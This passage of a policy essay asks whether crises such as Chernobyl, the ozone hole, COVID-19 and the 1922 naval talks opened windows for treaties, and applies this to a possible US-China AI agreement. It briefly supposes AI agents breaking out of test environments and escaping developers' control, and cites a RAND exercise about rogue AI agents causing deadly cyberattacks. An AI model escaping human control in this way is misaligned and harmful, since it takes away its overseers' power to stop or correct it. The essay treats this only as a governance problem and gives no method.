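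Even with the precise warning, only two in ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $22 of their $40. Contributions jumped in the round when the warning arrived and then tended to fall again, much as Kingdon would have expected, but this pattern was not quite statistically significant.

Real AI incidents are more like the vague warning. When agents break out of a test environment, governments learn that this can happen, but not how much more capable a system would have to be before nobody could shut it down. Unlike the players, they don't even know the range or the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others found no significant difference. It also reports that nearly all experiments with external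 shocks, such as extreme weather that damages a shared resource, found less cooperation afterwards. The exception involved two groups dealing with each other, the setup closest to the United States and China. But those shocks mostly made people poorer without giving them information about a future danger, so they are a poor match for a warning shot.

Governments could give themselves something to coordinate on by choosing a limit, for example on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. But fear of disaster would not keep them within it, because nobody would expect disaster to begin at exactly that point. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend treaties that change the incentives directly, for instance by restricting trade with countries that stay out.

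A precise scientific warning might not be enough either. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012), a theoretical study of the same problem, found that treaties can easily keep countries away from a known threshold when avoiding it costs little compared with the damage. When the net benefits are lower, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts. Five expensive poker chips cost little compared with a €15 loss, but a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would be giving up much more by agreeing to limit it.

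### Bargaining against the clock

The threshold games leave out bargaining, since players could act without first agreeing on anything. Other experiments had pairs of people bargain over shares before a deadline. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that agreements bunched in the final seconds. This held when they changed the conditions, even though the terms of the agreements varied. Lawyers behave similarly. In one sample of lawsuits, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

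An experiment with 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey suggests that shortening a deadline causes more negotiations to fail, rather than just bringing last-minute settlements forward. Pairs first took a general-knowledge quiz and then divided a salary budget by exchanging offers and messages on a computer. The better performer could point to a precedent for getting two thirds, while the other could argue for an even split. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The failure rate was 4.5% with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4% with 90 seconds, and 38.1% with 45 seconds.

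The pairs had time to exchange several offers even under the shortest deadline, so slow typing wasn't the main problem. Time pressure did more damage when their first proposals were far apart. Their dispute somewhat resembles one between a country that wants a treaty to reflect its lead in AI and a rival that insists on parity, and those countries would start far apart.

The wider research is more favourable to deadlines. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis by Alice Stuhlmacher and colleagues, found that high time pressure made people concede more and agree more often. It affected how people negotiated more strongly in simple talks than in complex ones, and less strongly when the opponent was inflexible. An AI treaty would be complex and the governments probably inflexible, so the Turkish result seems the better guide here, which is another reason to settle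 most differences before a shock comes.

Unlike the students, governments would not know when a window of opportunity will close. If negotiators wait because each is optimistic about its own bargaining power, a hidden deadline should discourage waiting, since they cannot plan to settle at the last minute. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) models a less reassuring possibility, in which reasonable negotiators copy the demands of stubborn ones, hoping the other side will give in first, and risk the deadline arriving before either does.

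Suppose a government could sign a deal worth 100 today. It expects a deal worth 115 if it waits a month, but there is a 10% chance that the window closes first and leaves it with no deal, which is worth 40 to it. Waiting is worth 107.5 on average, so it waits. If both governments keep reasoning this way for six months, there is a 47% chance that they end up without a deal. A summit with a fixed date could help by giving them a deadline they can both see. That deadline would be less binding than the one in the laboratory, because governments that fail to agree can usually meet again.

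Students may also be a poor stand-in for diplomats. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 people with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The experienced players were more likely to reject low offers than students and the general public were. This fits Young's view that a deal has to seem equitable to everyone, and it suggests that experiments with students could overstate the chances that countries would accept lopsided treaties. The study didn't test how the same people would behave with a national lead in AI at stake or a legislature to answer to.

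### Officials and experts in imaginary crises

Tabletop exercises represent AI competition more realistically than laboratory experiments do, but their evidence is less rigorous. The best-known series on AI races is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players represent governments and AI companies over several years of fictional progress. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Recurring themes included international agreements, doubts about how robust those agreements were, and unexpected crises that changed the course of the game.

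This sequence matches the claim about windows of opportunity, but the games cannot confirm it. The conclusions rest on the experience of the people who ran the games, who describe recurring patterns but do not report what share of games ended in cooperation. Facilitators also influence the outcomes. If the rules make uncontrolled AI likely to cause a catastrophe, sensible players will look for a treaty, so the agreement reflects what the designers believe about AI.

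Researchers could run the game as an experiment, with a crisis in half of the sessions and none in the rest. If players reached an agreement in 40% of sessions without a crisis and 60% of sessions with one, researchers would need nearly 200 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is more than four times as many as in the whole four-year series.

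In the Robot Insurgency scenario, published in 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, participants play senior US national security officials after a wave of deadly cyberattacks. They have to decide what to do before they know whether a foreign government or AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Participants' response depended heavily on which of the two was responsible.

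An accident that alarms both governments can still make them more hostile if Washington spends the first weeks, when attention is highest, suspecting Beijing. The exercise can show that American officials might get stuck on whether Beijing was responsible, but not how often the two countries would cooperate, because all the participants are on the same side.

These exercises are best at exposing problems their designers hadn't thought of, such as a missing phone line or a decision that nobody has the authority to make. They are much weaker evidence of how often an outcome would occur in real crises, because the players know that the simulation will end that day and that no company will lose a billion dollars if they agree to a pause.

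### What forecasts could add

Forecasters can quantify the claim that a shock makes an agreement more likely by estimating the chance of a binding US-China agreement if a serious AI incident happens by a certain date, and the chance if it doesn't.

Forecasts would depend heavily on how the question is worded. The dialogue of September 2026 might count as "an agreement on AI", while a text that both presidents had signed would not qualify if the question required a ratified treaty. A good question would cover only binding agreements with a published text and specify whether signature is enough. It would also need to define "serious incident", or forecasters might disagree about whether the Hugging Face hack had already met the condition.

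Even a well-worded pair of questions would not isolate the incident's effect. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that incidents have no effect on treaties. Fast progress brings a 60% chance of an incident and a 6% chance of a treaty, and slow progress brings 20% and 1%. A perfectly informed forecaster would still put the chance of a treaty at about 4.8% after an incident and 2.7% without one, because an incident is a sign that progress is fast.

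Prediction markets, where people bet on the answer, can also overstate the chance of unlikely events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is a treaty by the end of 2029 trades at 4 cents. Someone who is certain that there won't be one can put up 96 cents to win 4, a return of about 1.4% a year over three years. That is hardly worth the trouble unless the market also pays interest, so the price could stay at a few cents even if traders think a treaty is nearly impossible.

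Asking forecasters the same unconditional question repeatedly would be more informative. Those who believed a window had opened should raise their estimates within days of a shock and lower them as the window closed. If they never lowered them, they would be treating the change as permanent. The forecasts would still measure only what forecasters believe, but those beliefs would be recorded before anyone knew whether a treaty would follow.

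## Accidents and crises that did and did not produce treaties

The size of a disaster is a poor guide to whether governments will sign a treaty afterwards. Chernobyl had killed 31 people when governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents in September 1986, although later cancers added to the toll. COVID-19 led to 19 to 36 million excess deaths, according to estimates that Wilkinson and colleagues cite, but nearly seven years later the treaty it prompted is still not open for signature.

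Two comparisons of past crises, both made with AI in mind, suggest explanations for such differences. The Option Space, an AI geopolitics newsletter, looked at nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and pandemics. It concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to a treaty when suitable institutions exist, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political incentives align, and someone has a solution ready. Wilkinson and colleagues, who studied finance, cybersecurity and COVID-19, proposed four factors: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to act, whether institutional pathways exist, and whether incentives align.

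### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the American nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other governments sent observers, read the American reports and reviewed their own rules, but they did not push for a treaty.

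The Option Space's explanation is that the accident harmed no other country and exposed gaps only in American regulation. The claim about regulation seems too strong. According to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, the accident led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear energy, to issue guidelines on how states should exchange information and cooperate in a radiological emergency. So officials did see a gap in the arrangements between countries, but they addressed it with non-binding guidelines.

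In February 1982 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for a study of how countries could help each other after a nuclear accident. Experts from about 30 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met that summer, and a second group met in 1983. Their work led to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), which dealt with practical questions such as who directs foreign rescue teams, who pays them, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Two governments could use the guidelines as a model for an agreement or adopt them immediately in an emergency, but the guidelines did not require any state to ask for help, offer it or accept it. Separate guidelines soon covered which accidents a country should report to others.

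On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it for an explanation. The IAEA report on *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided on 21 May to convene experts to draft two agreements. Governments adopted both by consensus on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fifty countries, including both superpowers, signed immediately.

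The convention on early notification took effect in October 1986 and the one on assistance the following February. The assistance convention needed only three ratifications, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, far fewer than the nuclear test ban requires. A low threshold is an easy way to bring a treaty into force before attention fades.

The duties were modest. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that a country had to notify its neighbours and the IAEA of a major release only if the contamination was likely to cross a border and affect safety in another country. The notifying country could also insist that other governments keep the information confidential. The notification convention did not cover nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers separately pledged to disclose weapons accidents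 likely to affect a neighbour. Several countries wanted governments to report smaller accidents too, and the conference passed those proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, the agency's head, called the result the "common denominator that was achievable today".

The notification convention might not have made the Soviet Union report Chernobyl sooner. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to grasp the accident's scale and to realise that contamination would leave the country. A government could give the same excuse under the convention, because the duty to notify depends on its own judgement of where the contamination will go.

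The assistance convention also lets each state decide whether to help and on what terms, much as the 1984 guidelines did. But it added some obligations, such as requiring states to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available.

The conventions also did not address the expensive issues of compensation and plant safety. West European governments said contaminated food had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, but Moscow refused to compensate them. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994.

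Most governments also had a selfish reason to sign. Their delegations said nuclear energy remained essential and hoped the agreements would restore public confidence in it. Notification rules were an easy way to reassure voters without closing any reactors. Governments that have invested heavily in AI might sign a modest treaty after an accident for the same reason.

The shock probably did cause these treaties, at least in their binding, worldwide form. Many of the same governments had worked on the subject for years and settled for guidelines, but within a month of the explosion they wanted obligations. Choosing guidelines isn't quite the same as refusing a treaty, and obligations might have spread anyway, since some European countries had been signing bilateral agreements on notification and assistance since 1977. But nothing suggests that a worldwide treaty was otherwise imminent in 1986.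 Much of the treaties' content, however, did not come from the shock.

The Option Space argues that the Chernobyl conventions would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its rivals, and the agency had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. This is plausible, but the newsletter's examples suggest that the delay could have been shorter. Negotiations on the law of the sea took nine years, while the treaty banning anti-personnel mines took only 14 months, which is still nearly three times as long as the conventions took.

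In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident received the highest severity rating, the same as Chernobyl. That September, the IAEA's members adopted an action plan that created no legal obligations. Switzerland later proposed tightening the 1994 safety convention, but in 2015 the convention's members agreed on a non-binding declaration instead.

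When the Fukushima accident happened, the IAEA was at least as well prepared as it had been for Chernobyl in 1986, and the cause was just as clear. But most of the harm stayed in Japan, and Chernobyl had already produced the easy treaties. A new treaty would have required governments to accept costly rules about how they built and upgraded their own reactors. An existing agreement can make a second one harder to reach because the easiest commitments have already been made.

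### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but chemical companies delayed broader limits for years. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

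The Montreal Protocol was agreed 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole became public, but governments had chosen 1987 as the target year before most of them had heard of the hole. In March 1985, two months before the discovery became public, they adopted a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention. They had failed to agree on limits for CFCs, partly because the Americans and the Europeans wanted different kinds of limit, so they decided to keep talking and aim for a protocol in 1987.

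The hole also played a smaller part in the negotiations than one might expect. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had worked from the general theory of ozone loss because nobody yet knew what had caused the hole. Shortly after the signing, scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine from CFCs. The hole's discovery may still have changed what politicians at home would accept. As described earlier, Young credited it with getting stalled talks moving, and that could be true even if delegates rarely mentioned it.

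The Option Space emphasizes the groundwork more. The UN Environment Programme had set up the talks, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered compromises. President Reagan's administration, which usually opposed regulation, backed a strong treaty, partly because the evidence had convinced Secretary of State George Shultz. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, switched from opposing regulation to supporting it.

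In 1986 DuPont was still saying that substitutes could take about five years, and that it would develop them only if regulation created a market. The Option Space therefore probably oversimplifies when it says that DuPont switched because it already had profitable substitutes. International limits would create a market for substitutes and, unlike American regulation alone, would also apply to DuPont's foreign competitors. The treaty thus became attractive to a powerful opponent before the alternative technology was on sale, which fits the route through changed costs better than the route through shared alarm.

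So the hole probably hastened the protocol or made it stricter, but governments might well have reached some agreement without it.

The Montreal Protocol also shows that a weak agreement need not close the window for a stronger one. The 1987 text required only a halving of the main CFCs, and the fund that helps developing countries comply was added in 1990. But the protocol had procedures for tightening its limits as the science improved, and countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

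In 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol extended it without a new disaster, agreeing to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a complete American-led draft had been ready for years before the politics allowed it. Agreement became possible when the main governments changed their positions.

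### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

The SARS outbreak of 2003 spread between continents quickly, but an international effort contained it within about four months. Two years later, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks. The Regulations bind every WHO member that doesn't opt out in time, so governments did accept new legal duties after SARS. The Option Space doesn't count the revision as a new binding treaty, which is true in a narrow sense.

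They had started the revision in 1995, however, so SARS hastened an agreement that was already on its way.

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 did not produce a new treaty. WHO was late to declare an emergency, and experts called for better international coordination, but those calls led to no new obligations. Most of the deaths were in three poor countries with little influence over what other governments negotiated.

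COVID-19 then killed people worldwide. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but member states did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In the meantime, they amended the International Health Regulations, which was quicker because the procedure already existed.

The agreement can't bind anyone yet, although WHO calls it "a legally binding international instrument". Governments postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get access to vaccines, tests and treatments in return. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take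 effect.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, and WHO's members gave them another year. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and three more rounds are due between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. If negotiators meet it, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

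*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) describes rival proposals for the annex from the African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and binding contracts, but they differ on who holds the samples and data, when these may be shared, and when the duty to share benefits begins. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts for manufacturers or only minimum requirements that WHO would fill in later.

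Young's veil of uncertainty may explain some of the difference from Chernobyl. Any country with nuclear reactors could imagine being the source of the next accident or downwind of it, so a duty to notify didn't obviously favour anyone. After COVID-19, governments knew fairly well which of them had vaccine manufacturers and which had spent months waiting for vaccines, so they could predict who would gain and who would lose from a rule reserving part of production for WHO.

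The urgency has also gone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush, because the stakes were so high. But WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in November that "the deadline is the next pandemic, which could arrive at any time."

The United States is not taking part in the agreement. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, and it also rejected the latest amendments to the Health Regulations (*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, 2026, from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News). American drug companies might still sign contracts with WHO, but the agreement would not oblige their government to make sure they honoured them. A comparable AI treaty without the United States would be in a worse position, because American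 companies build so many of the systems it would have to cover.

COVID-19 is more likely than SARS or the ozone hole to have caused an agreement, because governments weren't already negotiating a pandemic treaty when it began, even though experts had asked for more coordination after Ebola. The agreement has taken so long partly because there were no earlier negotiations to build on.

### Finance and cyberattacks

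Governments can coordinate strongly after a shock without signing a treaty. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, credit froze and banks failed in many countries at once. The following April, the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, agreed to turn an existing forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks and coordinates standards. In December 2010, a committee of banking regulators published Basel III, rules that made banks hold more capital against losses.

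Neither the board's charter nor Basel III is a treaty. The charter creates no legal obligations, and Basel III has no force until each country puts it into its own law. Most major financial centres have done so, including the United States, China and the EU. Unlike the Chernobyl conventions, which no one can enforce, the rules can then be enforced against banks by domestic regulators. For example, banks above a certain score for global importance automatically face closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

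The disadvantage is that governments can back away from their commitments without breaking international law. Regulators agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017, and the United States and Britain have repeatedly delayed implementing it.

The crisis seems to have changed what regulators wanted as well as how fast they moved. The previous rules, Basel II, had let large banks rely more on their own models to decide how much capital they needed. Basel III reduced that reliance. Regulators would no doubt have revised the rules eventually, but they probably would not have made them so much stricter without the crisis.

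Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the quick response to harm to all the major economies at once, a shared understanding of how the panic spread, and the emergency powers of central banks and finance ministries. They also note that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis hurt many of them too. An agreement among the main AI powers could easily treat other countries the same way.

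The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a much weaker example. The program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers within a day and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted hospitals across England and cost around $8 billion worldwide. A lone researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

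Officials and security companies shared information well, and Britain afterwards centralised how it handles major cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues say WannaCry also helped clarify which targets governments should leave alone, such as hospitals, but the UN norms they refer to date from 2015, before the attack. In June 2017, a month after the attack, the UN expert group working on those norms failed to agree on a new report. Its successors later reaffirmed the norms, and some experts think WannaCry gave useful context to those talks, though that is much weaker than causing an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack produced "minimal international governance".

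### The cases side by side

In this table, the time runs from the shock to the adoption of the main result.

| Shock | Already in place | Result | Binding internationally? | Time | Probable effect of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA | Guidelines on emergency assistance | No | 58 months | Started work that negotiators used after Chernobyl |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Framework treaty, talks aiming for 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Yes | 28 months | Hastened or strengthened it |
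| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA and its guidelines | Two conventions | Yes, but modest | 5 months | Caused the binding form |
| SARS, 2003 | Revision of the Health Regulations under way | Revised Regulations | Yes, with an opt-out | 26 months | Hastened it |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Basel rules and a forum of officials | Financial Stability Board, Basel III | No, but national laws bind banks | 7 and 27 months | Made the rules stricter |
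| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA and its conventions | Action plan | No | 6 months | Caused the plan, but no treaty |
| Ebola, 2014 | Revised Health Regulations | No new treaty | No | None | Exposed weaknesses |
| WannaCry, 2017 | UN norms from 2015 | National reforms | No | None | Little effect between states |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO and the Health Regulations | Pandemic Agreement | Not yet | 64 months | Caused the negotiations |

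The Chernobyl conventions were the quickest binding result, and they started from finished guidelines. The ozone and SARS agreements took over two years and came out of negotiations or revisions that were already under way. The Pandemic Agreement had no comparable draft and took more than five years, not counting its annex.

Preparation makes it hard to prove that shocks create windows for agreement. The more governments have prepared, the faster they can act after a shock, but the more likely they are to have agreed eventually without one. The Chernobyl conventions are the best evidence in the table because the preparatory work had been written down before the accident, but governments had not made it binding.

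### Testing the five conditions

Chernobyl meets all five of The Option Space's conditions, but it is a weak test of them because the list was partly based on Chernobyl. The 2008 financial crisis is a fairer test because the newsletter didn't include it. It also seems to meet all five: institutions existed, the causes were reasonably clear, the harm crossed borders, the main governments wanted to act, and regulators had earlier rules to build on. Yet the crisis didn't lead to a treaty. The conditions may be better at predicting cooperation than its legal form.

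Existing institutions seem to greatly speed up the making of a treaty, but they clearly don't guarantee one. The IAEA existed during all three nuclear accidents, but only Chernobyl led to a treaty.

A clear cause doesn't distinguish the nuclear accidents either. It may not even be necessary, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole, though they did have a good general theory linking CFCs to ozone loss. The Option Space describes the dispute over where COVID-19 came from as a barrier to cooperation. That is probably true of relations between Washington and Beijing, but the annex talks have stalled over vaccines and samples, and proof of the virus's origin wouldn't settle who gets the vaccines.

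Cross-border harm is a better predictor of treaties. It distinguishes Chernobyl, which led to treaties, from Three Mile Island and, to a lesser extent, Fukushima, which did not. But WannaCry also caused harm across borders and led to little international agreement, and COVID-19 caused harm worldwide, yet governments were slow to agree.

Political alignment is the condition most likely to appear to fit the outcome in hindsight. In early 1985, the US president opposed regulation and DuPont opposed limits, so a careful observer would probably have judged that political alignment on the ozone layer was missing. It emerged within about two years. As with Young's hypotheses, researchers would have to rate alignment before they knew the outcome, for instance by asking who would lose money or power under a specific draft and whether those parties could block it.

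There is better evidence that ready solutions help produce treaties, provided that a "solution" means a text that governments could adopt. The guidelines served as that text after Chernobyl. A technical fix is not enough. A patch existed before the WannaCry attack, but installing it didn't require a treaty. A technical fix isn't always necessary either, since DuPont's substitutes for CFCs weren't ready when the Montreal Protocol was agreed in 1987.

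Nine cases are too few to show which conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't appear in the sample. Both papers also mostly use cases that people already talk about. The Option Space rightly calls its list a rough map, not a predictive model.

### Testing Chatham House's factors

Wilkinson and colleagues' factors overlap with these. Their institutional pathways factor is close to the newsletter's institutions factor, and their aligned incentives factor has the same hindsight problem as political alignment.

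Framing, meaning how people describe a crisis's scope and who is responsible for it, is more distinctive. They argue that governments can justify extraordinary cooperation when people see an incident as a shared international threat. But an alarming frame can also turn governments inward. Wilkinson and colleagues note that British policymakers gained access to extra resources by treating COVID-19 as a security threat. Wealthy countries also used their resources to secure vaccines for themselves first. If a government frames an AI disaster as a matter of national security, it may get money for its own defences more easily than support for a treaty.

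The evidence on concentrated authority is mixed. Such authority helped in 2008, when central banks and finance ministries could act without waiting for new laws. But nobody had it after Chernobyl. The IAEA couldn't give orders to either superpower, and 94 delegations adopted the conventions by consensus. The Montreal Protocol also came out of ordinary bargaining. Concentrated authority probably matters more for emergency measures and informal standards, which officials can adopt themselves, than for treaties.

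When they sum up their cases, Wilkinson and colleagues use a slightly different list, which drops framing and aligned incentives and adds equal harm to all the major powers and a shared understanding of the facts. Equal harm is not a very good test. The fallout from Chernobyl fell mainly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe, and hardly on the United States, which signed the resulting treaty on the first day. COVID-19 badly hurt every major power. Governments probably agreed to the treaty after Chernobyl because it required so little of them, whether or not the accident had harmed them.

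A limit on advanced AI would require Washington and Beijing to give up much more than a duty to report accidents would. An agreement to notify each other when an AI system escapes its developers' control would be closer to the Chernobyl conventions, and these cases give more reason to expect that kind of agreement after a shock than a limit. But The Option Space points out that no AI body has both the technical expertise and the diplomatic standing of the IAEA. In 1986, the IAEA board that ordered the draft conventions met within a month of the explosion, and its experts had guidelines to start from.

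## Wars, weapons and arms agreements

Arms agreements are a harder test of the claim about windows of opportunity than treaties on accidents or pollution. They also resemble AI agreements more closely, because each side gives up something it might later need against the other.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern missile treaties. It concludes that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states give it up. States have largely stopped using poison gas but have kept their nuclear weapons, which are more horrible. A shock therefore has to change a lot before rivals will limit a weapon they value.

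### The navies of 1922

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during the war, and Britain had to try to match them. According to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, feared that if the Washington conference failed, Britain would face an arms race that it could not afford and lacked the political will to endure. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, adds that Britain could expect to finish only third in such a race.

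The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing a ten-year halt to building capital ships, the largest warships. Navies would scrap the ones under construction, and the United States, Britain and Japan would keep fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Twelve weeks later, five countries signed a treaty with these limits, which Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) reproduces:

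| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches. Navies had to make most surplus ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty taking effect, and had another year to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the navies soon began competing to build more of them.

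Each navy knew from the ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty exactly where it would stand, so uncertainty about who would gain can't explain the agreement. The Japanese navy thought it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The Americans agreed with that estimate, so they insisted on 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half times the tonnage of the largest battleship allowed. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overruled his own officers' protests and accepted 60%. In return he got a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the American bases in the Philippines and Guam.

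Britain accepted naval parity with the United States while its own fleet was still larger. The Japanese delegation put the ratio of the existing British, American and Japanese fleets at 147 to 100 to 70.5. Britain agreed because it expected to lose its lead anyway, which is roughly the bargain that Ikenberry's theory predicts.

America's willingness to sign is harder to explain, since it could probably have won the race. But Senator William Borah was leading a campaign in Congress for disarmament talks, and many voters wanted cuts. The ability to outbuild everyone gives a country less bargaining power if its legislature may refuse to fund the building. Revulsion at the war contributed to voters' desire for cuts, so fear also played some part in the treaty. Still, as Leicht argues, changed costs best explain the timing.

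The treaty took effect in August 1923 and ran until the end of 1936. Any member could leave at that point by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and had no intention of enlarging its navy. Three years later, Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

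By then, the moderates who had worried about the cost in 1922 had lost control of Japanese policy. A treaty that relies on governments wanting to save money can fail when one of them stops caring about the cost, although this one held for over 13 years. In AI, the equivalent of Britain's position would be a government or group of investors that could no longer pay for data centres, which could happen without any accident.

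### The bomb and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 was a clear strategic shock. For several months afterwards, officials in the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, seriously considered giving them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute this to fear of atomic war, the experience of the Second World War, the new international institutions America was building, and a well-organised campaign by scientists.

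In March 1946 a group of consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced the most detailed scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections would not be enough to stop governments from cheating, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's supply of uranium and other bomb materials and to run all the dangerous plants. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Power stations would get "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

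The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and it called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. The first step would have been a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would have given up its bombs only in the later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have stopped halfway after giving up little.

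The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days. He proposed a treaty under which all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of it taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

The order of the steps mattered because the side that moved first would lose most if the process broke down. Suppose full international control is worth 10 to each government, and no agreement is worth 4. If the process breaks down halfway, the side that moved first gets 0 and the other gets 6. The second mover gains by signing whether or not the process finishes. The first mover should sign only if it thinks the process has more than a 40% chance of finishing. If both put the chance at 20%, each will propose a plan in which the other goes first, and each will reject the other's plan.

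Smaller steps would help. If a breakdown left the first mover with 3 instead of 0, it would sign even if the chance of completion were only about 14%. But the steps were hard to divide in 1946, because once the Soviet Union had revealed the location of a mine or factory, it couldn't make that location secret again.

The two governments might have failed to agree on international control even if they had trusted each other completely. Full disarmament would have left the Americans knowing how to build a bomb while the Soviets were still learning, and Hiroshima had led Stalin to speed up his own programme. The Soviet government may well have preferred having its own bomb in a few years to any form of international control. American officials had no agreed estimate of how long their monopoly would last, and a government that overestimates its lead has less reason to negotiate it away. Two senior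 science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the Soviet test of August 1949 still surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, though they warn that historians have studied the Soviet side much less.

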